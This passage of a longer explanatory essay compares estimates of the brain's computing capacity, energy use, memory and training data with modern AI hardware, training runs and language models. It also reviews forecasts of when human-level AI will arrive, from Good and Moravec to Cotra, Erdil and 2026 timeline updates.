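2. Suppose that the visual cortex devotes 1% of its capacity to this sort of task. It has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.
3. Divide 10^12 by that share. The whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

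Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the share of 1% "very made-up". With other choices, he gets results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He treats the result as weak evidence that the range he got by counting synapses is not far too low.

### How much of the brain does one task use?

A purpose-built device only has to match the part of the brain that its task uses. The shares in Carlsmith's calculation allow a rough comparison if the whole-brain figure comes from counting synapses and not from the network itself. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and naming objects takes 0.01% to 0.1% of that, the task uses 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

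Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025). That is roughly 300 to 3,000 times the brain's budget for the task. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the growth in peak speed at about threefold every two years. If that has continued, the best chips of 2026 perform around 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Less favourable assumptions give a higher estimate. Suppose the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the visual cortex accounts for 10% of that, and recognising an object uses the whole visual cortex. The task then requires 10^16 FLOP/s, which is about what 32 A100s can supply and slightly more than one 2026 chip can. That is still a small amount of hardware for a company or a university.

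The comparison works less well for tasks that have no dedicated brain region. A doctor breaking bad news to a patient uses sight, hearing, memory, medical knowledge and a sense of how the patient feels, and no one knows what fraction of her brain the task doesn't use. For such a task, it is safer to compare the machine with the whole brain.

### Energy and the claim that brains are efficient

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, a result known as Landauer's principle. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. Even an ideal one, running on the brain's power and erasing just one bit per FLOP, could not exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and at eight bits per FLOP the limit is about 10^21. (Sandberg's limit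 of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he uses a smaller energy per bit.)

A computer could need more FLOP/s than this limit to match the brain, because the brain might do something with few erasures that takes a digital computer a great many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several experts were confident that it is far lower.

Whether the brain is extremely efficient, as people often say, depends on what counts as an operation. Sandberg calculates its efficiency in two ways. If each synapse does as much work as a Hodgkin–Huxley simulation, the brain operates within a factor of about 17 of the physical limit. If each spike is one yes-or-no decision that erases one bit, the brain uses about 10^11 times more energy than physics requires.

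Comparisons with chips have the same problem. The A100 performs about 0.78 trillion operations a second per watt. *More than MACs* (2025) counts synaptic operations and puts the brain at 3.5 to 35 trillion a second per watt, which makes it about 4 to 45 times as efficient as the A100. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in the survey it uses fall below even the lower figure, though the paper says the gap could close within a decade. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* puts the brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, or 40,000 trillion per watt, which makes it about 50,000 times as efficient as the A100. Both comparisons use the same chip, and nearly all of the difference comes from the guess about the brain.

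The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, not far short of what all of humanity consumes. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10^20 operations a second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, which is more than most estimates for the brain. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s with the efficiency of an A100 would need about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly what a hair dryer uses.

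Some forecasters assume that machines will need more computing capacity than the brain because the brain is so efficient. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it by one or two powers of ten, to about 3 × 10^16, for the tasks that are hardest to automate. This increase is cautious, but the energy figures do not show that it is needed. A brain can use little power per operation and still use far more operations than the task needs, as it does when a person sorts a list. A machine with a good electricity supply also does not need to match the brain's 20 watts, although a small flying robot might.

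### Moving and storing data

Arithmetic units sit idle when the numbers they need have not arrived. For that reason AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The test gives a computer a large random network of points and links, and measures how many links it can follow each second as it searches the network. Nobody can run the test on a brain, but a brain is itself a network, and a spike that crosses a synapse follows one link. The estimate is:

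1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) gives a short version of this estimate. At the time, the supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so the brain was between one and thirty times as fast as Sequoia.

This measure is useful because spikes are easier to count than whatever computation the brain does with them. But it leaves out communication within neurons, and it assumes that following a link in the test is equivalent to sending a spike. To convert the result to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio it found in eight supercomputers, about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This conversion works only if the brain balances arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do, and there is no particular reason to think it does. A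 looser comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also based on communication, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

Memory may be a tighter constraint than either. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. For 10^14 synapses, that is about 59 terabytes. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synaptic strengths would take more than 700 of them, although three or four could supply 10^15 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, it would take more than 7,000. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the connections at every step.

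The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes arithmetic about 240 times faster, memory about 10 times and the links about 5 times. A brain avoids some of this data movement because a synapse stores its own strength where it is used. Computers partly make up for slow memory by handling many requests together, so that each number they fetch serves several requests.

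A device built for one task also needs less memory than the whole brain. If naming objects takes 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's 59 terabytes, a device that only names objects needs 6 to 59 gigabytes, which fits on one A100.

### How much computation do the largest AI systems use?

The largest training runs now use far more compute than most estimates of the brain's lifetime compute. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the middle estimate of lifetime compute, 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds, so Grok 4's training used about five times the top of the range. Lifetime compute would be larger only under the much higher estimates that count what happens inside neurons. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^30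 FLOP, or about 2,000 times Grok 4's training.

Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, one finishing in December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes of brain computation on the middle estimate.

The compute used to run a system is harder to compare, because developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading 2026 systems. A language model uses roughly two FLOP per active parameter (the adjustable numbers it draws on) to produce each fragment of a word. A system with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 fragments a second would therefore perform about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for the brain. Such a system could use less computation than a brain while it writes, even if its training took as much as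 a brain performs in hundreds of lifetimes.

Developers could spend much more on running a system if a task justified it. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. That is 400 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 and four times the top of the range he finds plausible, but far less than 10^21.

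## Does enough capacity tell us when the right program will be found?

By most estimates, engineers can already build a machine with as much computing capacity as a brain. They still have to find a program that uses it well, and knowing the capacity gives only a loose idea of when they will. Forecasts based on the brain have given dates from 1993 to 2052.

Most of them passed over the search for the program, but Erdil puts a number on it. He lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task the brain can perform:

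1. Running compute of 10^15 FLOP/s.
2. Training compute of 10^24 FLOP, the middle estimate of lifetime compute.
3. A training algorithm that is much smaller than 100 megabytes and takes much less than 10^45 FLOP to discover by some form of evolutionary search.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

These are roughly the resources with which a newborn grows into an adult who can do the task. In March 2025, Erdil judged that AI developers already had enough compute and data for most tasks. This was a recent development, since their largest training runs had passed 10^24 FLOP only about two years earlier. People still outperformed machines in many domains, and he inferred that developers lacked the algorithm. (On this view, an algorithm with poor sample efficiency, one that needs far more experience than a child does, is simply a worse algorithm.)

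The 100 megabytes is the size of the algorithm, while the 10^45 FLOP is a limit on the computation needed to find it. If someone guessed the right algorithm tomorrow without doing that computation, the machine would work just as well.

### Where the two limits come from

Erdil uses the human genome to set an upper limit on the size of the learning algorithm a baby is born with. The genome has about three billion letters, and since there are four kinds of letter, each carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of that, so the instructions for building the entire body, including the learning algorithm, have to fit in roughly 75 megabytes.

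A genome only works inside a cell, though, and the cell's chemistry does part of the job without being specified in the genome. A programmer would have to write out whatever parts of that chemistry matter, so the program could be longer than the genome.

Erdil's limit of 10^45 FLOP on the useful computation evolution can have done comes from thermodynamics. He gives no calculation, but Landauer's principle allows a rough check. Erasing 10^45 bits at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^24 joules, about as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth in 200 days. Over four billion years, sunlight could have powered nearly 10^55 erasures, so physics alone allows almost ten billion times Erdil's limit. He also has to assume, reasonably enough, that nearly all of that sunlight did something other than useful computation, such as warming the sea.

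Shulman and Bostrom offer figures that lead to a similar number by another route. They suppose that the world's 10^19 insects have as many neurons each as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and add a factor of ten for all other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, and a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s:

10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^44 FLOP

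This is close to 10^45, although the most detailed neuron models would make it about ten million times larger.

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know whether engineers could get human-level intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. They calculated that the computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to finish in a year, though the inputs they list actually give at least 10^34. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16 FLOP/s. Computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would bring a 10^15-fold improvement, just enough to reach the bottom of their range.

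Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection took place in contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A cleverer animal could also lose out because its brain used too much energy. Avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing between those numbers. Engineers may also need some extra computation, because evolution tested its designs in the real world, while a computer has to simulate some kind of world to test them in.

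### From a limit to a probability

Erdil assumes that the search for the right program will take between the amount of computation AI developers have already used and 10^45 FLOP, and he gives each power of ten in that range the same probability. He estimates that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025, and he expects that total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade.

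Starting from 10^30, 15 powers of ten are left to search, and developers will cover three of them by 2030. That gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of finding the algorithm. Starting from 10^26, the chance is 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halves the 20% because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

He thinks the real chance is significantly higher. Developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and on running the system, and they can spread the cost of one training run over every copy they use. Each evolved brain had to fit into a skull and be trained separately.

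The 20% depends heavily on how one spreads the probability. In each of these cases, the developers' total grows a thousandfold:

| Assumption about the cost of the search | Chance of finding the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Every power of ten from 10^30 to 10^45 is equally likely | 20% |
| Every power of ten from 10^26 to 10^45 is equally likely | 16% |
| Every power of ten from 10^30 to 10^35 is equally likely | 60% |
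| Every power of ten from 10^30 to 10^60 is equally likely | 10% |
| Most likely near 10^30, falling steadily to nothing at 10^45 | 36% |
| Least likely near 10^30, rising steadily to a peak at 10^45 | 4% |
| Every number of FLOP up to 10^45 is equally likely | one in a trillion |

The assumption in the bottom row puts 90% of the probability between 10^44 and 10^45, a range no developer will reach this century. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption, but it also spreads probability evenly. Since there is more than one way to do that, Erdil's choice of powers of ten is a judgement about how searches tend to go.

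It is also unclear what counts as searching. xAI's enormous training run for Grok 4 tested roughly one learning algorithm. Companies use most of the computation they pay for to train and run systems they have already designed. A researcher can also think of a good idea without adding anything to the total computation.

A probability for 2030 also doesn't determine what happens afterwards. Under Erdil's main assumption, developers reach an even chance of success after 7.5 powers of ten of growth. That happens around 2039 if they keep up the pace he expects for this decade, or around 2060 if growth slows after 2030 to tenfold every 6.7 years.

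### Could evolution have been lucky?

Evolution may have been lucky on Earth. Even if it found human intelligence using less than 10^45 FLOP, such a search could usually take far more, just as winning the lottery with a single ticket doesn't show that one ticket is usually enough.

Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with one where it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, people who wonder how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not be there to wonder. This observation selection effect weakens the inference that intelligence was not hard to evolve because evolution produced it.

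How much it weakens that step depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for the outcome with more people, by a hundred to one. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

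Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, since every civilisation observes that it exists. The Self-Indication Assumption instead makes our existence overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because there would then be 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Someone who accepts this second assumption should keep that conclusion even if biologists found evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, it certainly does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many readers will find this too much to conclude from so little, and they then examine what the biological record shows without the assumption.

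Their best evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses still developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, have gone further. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another case. The selection effect does not explain the intelligence of these animals, because we would be here to study them whether or not they were clever. So it was probably not very hard for evolution to get from a primitive nervous system to a crow's.

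Luck could still have played a part at several points. Nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor may have had some rare feature that made all the later brains possible. A crow's brain may work in a way that does not scale up, just as a chess program does not become a general thinker on a faster computer. No other species has reached the human level, so that last step could be the improbable one, though people may have prevented any rival by occupying the niche first. In slides for MIRI, an AI research institute, Shulman presents the animal evidence as leaving three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step was hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend.

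The timing of evolution gives a second kind of evidence. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, then among the planets that complete them all in time, the share that have finished by a fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. People appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion left, so f is 0.80. About 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did if there were seven hard steps, but fewer than one in a billion would if there were a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably not many hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago.

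That limits the number of steps but not their difficulty. On planets that succeed, a step with odds of one in a million takes about as long as one with odds of one in a trillion.

They judge that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument, which seems fair. The effect does mean that some of the probability in Erdil's forecast belongs above 10^45. If half of it does, his 20% becomes 10% before he halves it for model error. Engineers' progress gives clearer evidence about the search, because we would still have been here to observe a failure, such as neural networks never learning to recognise photographs.

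### The dates forecasters have named

Good's 1970 prediction was the first of several. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil named a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| Forecaster | Figure from biology | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | Size of the brain | 1993, give or take ten years |
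| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | Between 2010 and about 2030, depending on who reads him |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^16 operations a second | 2029 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Several estimates of training compute | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
| Erdil, 2025 | 10^45 FLOP of search | 10% or more by 2030 |

Cotra's percentages appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and Kurzweil's figures in Erdil's article. Moravec's prediction is less clear. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) says Moravec forecast human-level AI around 2010, and criticises him for it. In the comments, Paul Christiano quotes the relevant passage, a hardware forecast that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano reads Moravec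 as expecting the main effects of AI between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo found a prediction in Moravec's book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

Moravec was nearly right about the supercomputers, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Forecasts like this are typically close because, as long as the computing power available for a given price doubles every year, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's capacity shifts the hardware date by only ten years. This doubling doesn't limit how wrong a forecast can be about when the right program will be found.

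Cotra tried to do better by estimating the computation needed to produce a system as well as to run it. Her main method starts with the size of a neural network comparable to the brain. She estimated how many examples it would need to learn from, and so how much computation its training would take. She then projected when a company could afford that training, given falling prices, rising budgets, and algorithms that halve the computation needed every two or three years. Because this was uncertain, she combined the result with other biological anchors, including the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime, the size of the genome, and the computation done by evolution.

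### Does biology constrain the date at all?

Yudkowsky argues that all these forecasts fail for the same reason. The date of a human-level system depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power the system would need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good measure of knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the amount of computing power required.

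Suppose a company can afford 10^27 FLOP for training today and ten times more every two years. If a human-level system takes 10^33 FLOP and methods never improve, the company can train one in 12 years. If better methods also cut the requirement tenfold every two years, it can do so in six. If today's methods would fail with any amount of compute, the company has to wait until someone invents others. We can't tell which of these cases we are in from facts about neurons.

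Yudkowsky makes the same point with electricity. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use power in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about power.

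His more specific objection is to Cotra's treatment of algorithms. If algorithmic progress only halves the computing power needed every two or three years, then programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used ten years later. He doubts that they could have. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, and extra computing power did little for the methods they had. He also complained that Cotra's median forecast was 30 years from when she wrote, which matches Platt's law, an old joke that every forecast of human-level AI puts it 30 years away.

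Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but finds the method useful for setting a bound. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's similar argument that once a company can afford to build transformative AI in one expensive way, someone will probably build it that way or more cheaply. New ideas can bring the date forward, so her estimate works as a soft upper limit. Cotra still treated her median as a rough central estimate, because she thought other errors pushed the estimate in the opposite direction.

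This reply works only if the expensive method would work. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, and that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Events since then favour Karnofsky. Developers have kept the large trained networks and added new training methods, and the results have gone well past the level Yudkowsky had in mind. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the current boom and with being right that larger networks would keep getting better.

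Shulman gave a different defence in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, arguing that if one input has changed far more than the others, a forecaster should pay it the most attention. Computing power has grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few powers of ten. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, since they can run more experiments.

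Chess suggests that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the level of play. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with modern chess software. Modern software would have cut the computing cost of that win by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of more than a thousand, so hardware looks more important at that level. For playing at the level of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs barely improve on faster machines.

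Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that extra power helps each algorithm only within a certain range, which would explain both results. If so, capacity predicts progress fairly well as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time. They have done so for long stretches, but that could change.

Yudkowsky does think biology has one modest use. A person in 1960 with an unlimited computer and no idea how minds work might have had to repeat evolution, which would take around 10^43 operations. Someone who knew exactly what to do would need no more computation than a single brain uses. As knowledge grows, the computation needed falls from the first figure towards the second. He estimates that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting all its numbers to reduce its errors, has already cut it by a factor of 10^10. If Erdil lowered the top of his range by that much, to 10^35,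 his estimated chance of success by 2030 would rise from 20% to 60%.

### How the dates look at the end of 2026

The best-known current forecasts hardly use comparisons with the brain. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It has since revised its dates several times by large amounts, though the milestones also differ a little between revisions. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put the arrival of an automated coder, a system that an AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers, in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. By the time of the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, one of its members, had moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

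The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

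Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They support their new dates by extending trends in how much of Anthropic's research is automated, how much faster AI makes its users, and how good AI is at judging which research to pursue. These trends give dates from 2027 to the middle of 2028.

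This fits Erdil's advice to extrapolate for tasks that machines can already partly do. It also shows that an extrapolated date can change a lot, since one new measurement moved it by more than a year.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, Cotra's median of 2052 will be about 25 years too late as a central estimate, though it will have held as an upper limit. Moravec's forecast will look better than his critics allowed. Karnofsky argued in his reply that a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 for a technology nobody knew how to build would be impressive even if it was off by a few decades.

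Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 could prove almost exactly right, but much of that would be luck. He based it on the speed of a fully developed brain and the falling price of hardware, and left out the computation needed for training. A computer running at the 10^16 operations a second he estimated for the brain would have needed about 1,600 years to train Grok 4.

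## Does it matter that the brain had evolution and a childhood to learn from?

Kurzweil's estimate was for an adult's brain, which has already done most of its learning. The brain's design evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and learning in childhood supplied the rest of its ability. An engineer who wants a machine to perform as well has to find a substitute for both evolution and childhood, and how hard that is depends on what each contributed.

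### What the genome can carry

Whatever a brain inherits has to fit in the genome. The genome holds 750 megabytes, of which natural selection seems to preserve about 75. The strengths of the brain's 10^14 synapses could store about 59 terabytes, some 800,000 times as much as the useful part of the genome. Recording where each connection goes would take another 450 terabytes, because it takes 36 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck and puts it at a factor of a million or more.

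*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which looks too low for three billion letters. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay, puts it at 3 gigabytes, the size of a file that uses one byte per letter. Even 3 gigabytes is too small to list the strengths of the brain's 10^14 connections.

Erdil concludes that the genome codes for the brain's architecture, learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that experience sets the connections. On this view, evolution searched through ways of designing and training a network, and each child then trains one. This undermines a common defence of AI's need for so much data, which treats evolution as the child's pretraining (the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text). The genome is too small to store what pretraining produces, so the child has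 to do the equivalent herself.

A short rule can still replace a lot of experience. Suppose a network looks for edges in a photograph 256 pixels square, using nine numbers at each position. If it learns them separately for every position, it has to learn about 590,000 numbers. With one line of code that makes it use the same nine everywhere, it has to learn only nine. Seventy-five megabytes leaves room for many such rules. Spiders spin webs without being taught, and The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that inherited circuits of this kind explain why animals need so little data.

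Language also contains far too little information to fill the synapses. The 200 million or so words a person takes in by adulthood would occupy about 1.2 gigabytes as plain text, much closer to the size of the genome than to the synapses' 59 terabytes. Most of what the synapses store must come from the other senses, or else much of the wiring is repetitive or left to chance. The genome is too small to contain the adult's program, but its size doesn't show how much a good starting point helps. Researchers can investigate that by giving machines roughly what a child gets.

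### A child's words and a model's

Language suits the comparison because researchers can count the words that both children and language models learn from. Children hear two to seven million words a year, according to a 2017 estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), or 20 to 70 million by age ten. Developers train the leading models of 2026 on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*. That is at least 100,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard, and possibly several million times. In a similar comparison, Frank (2023) found a gap of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times.

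Much of the extra text that language models learn from covers things no child knows. Llama 3, a 2024 model, learned from as many as 15 trillion tokens. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bigger is not always better* that 17% of those tokens were computer code and that such training sets include dozens of languages.

The gap also narrows if one counts what a child sees and feels. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that this brings a person's total by adulthood to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would leave the model with perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times as much. The essay discounts this sensory data because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. That is a good reason to think no single sense is necessary, but it does not show that sensory data as a whole is unnecessary, because a blind child still hears, touches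 things and moves about.

### Training on a child's share of language

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The toys in the box are new" and "The toys in the box is new". A model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

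*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Wilcox and colleagues, who helped organise the challenge, take results like these as proof that a network can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text.

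Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, because a small model trained on 10 million words scores only 65% on a harder test that covers constructions children rarely hear. It hardly beats chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words does not help. Children have adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about that many words. The models also learn about as well from Wikipedia as from transcripts of talk with children, which suggests to Bazin and colleagues that children and models learn in different ways.

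The comparison also favours the models because most of them go through their text between three and ten times. The organisers defended this by arguing that people keep learning from their memories. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that people mostly stop attending to the world while replaying a memory, so for them replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

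The entrants who did best usually changed the network's design or what it was learning to predict. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) and Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues' *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) both report that giving the model easy text first, as parents do, seldom helped. The success of design changes fits the genome argument quite well, since a design takes few bits to write down and can change how much a learner gets from the same words. In 2024 no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' own models, and Charpentier and colleagues found such models still difficult to train a year later.

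### Learning from recordings of infants

BabyLM models start with written words, while a baby first has to find the words in a stream of sound. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in fifteen American homes for up to the first 1,000 days of a child's life, recording 12 to 14 hours a day. They collected between 6 and 27 million words for each of the eight children they have analysed so far.

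They trained a separate model for each child, starting from random numbers and presenting the speech in the order it happened. One part of the model divided the sound into pieces of 20 milliseconds and sorted them into types. Another part learned to predict the next piece. Once it could reliably predict a whole sequence, the model added that sequence to a dictionary. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over some speech from earlier days, to imitate what sleep may do for memory.

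After about a simulated year, the types matched the sounds of English. The models then learned thousands of words at about the same pace as the children. Models without the nightly rehearsal did poorly even with plenty of speech, and those given only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, as Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reports in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

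This is good evidence that ordinary talk at home contains enough information to learn a language's sounds and word forms without any built-in knowledge of that language. The match with the children is less impressive than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech and used three adjustable settings to account for differences between the children. Also, a dictionary entry is only a predictable string of sounds, whereas the parents reported which words their children understood or said.

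A model needs something for a word to refer to if it is to learn what the word means. In a 2024 study, a network trained on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, along with the speech around the child, learned to connect some words with objects. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which describes that study, tests models on a much larger collection of such video. The models did worse than expected on about 1,000 hours of real, messy footage, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*. But a two-year-old has been awake for roughly 8,000 hours, so nobody has yet trained a model on as much sight and sound as a child takes in by that age.

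### How much data can better training save?

Sample efficiency, the amount a learner gets out of a given amount of experience, improves with the size of the network. The brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters, so size might seem to explain the gap. A formula from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, allows a check. It gives a language model's prediction error, L, as

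L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers divide a fixed amount of compute in the best way, the parameter term comes out at 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term at all. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the model any worse, and D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve altogether.

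The formula assumes that the model reads each token once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to models that read the same data repeatedly, and separates the cases where compute, data or model size is the limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers can gain when they have little data but compute to spare. They used 200 million tokens, about what a person hears and reads by adulthood, and combined repeated passes, stronger safeguards against memorising the text, larger networks, and the averaging of several networks. Their baseline method would have needed about five times as much data to do as well. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, the data needed fell by a factor of 17.5.

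These large savings came from fairly simple changes, but they are small beside a 100,000-fold gap. Even if the two savings could be multiplied, which is doubtful because the methods overlap, the gap would still be more than a thousandfold.

### When more data is enough

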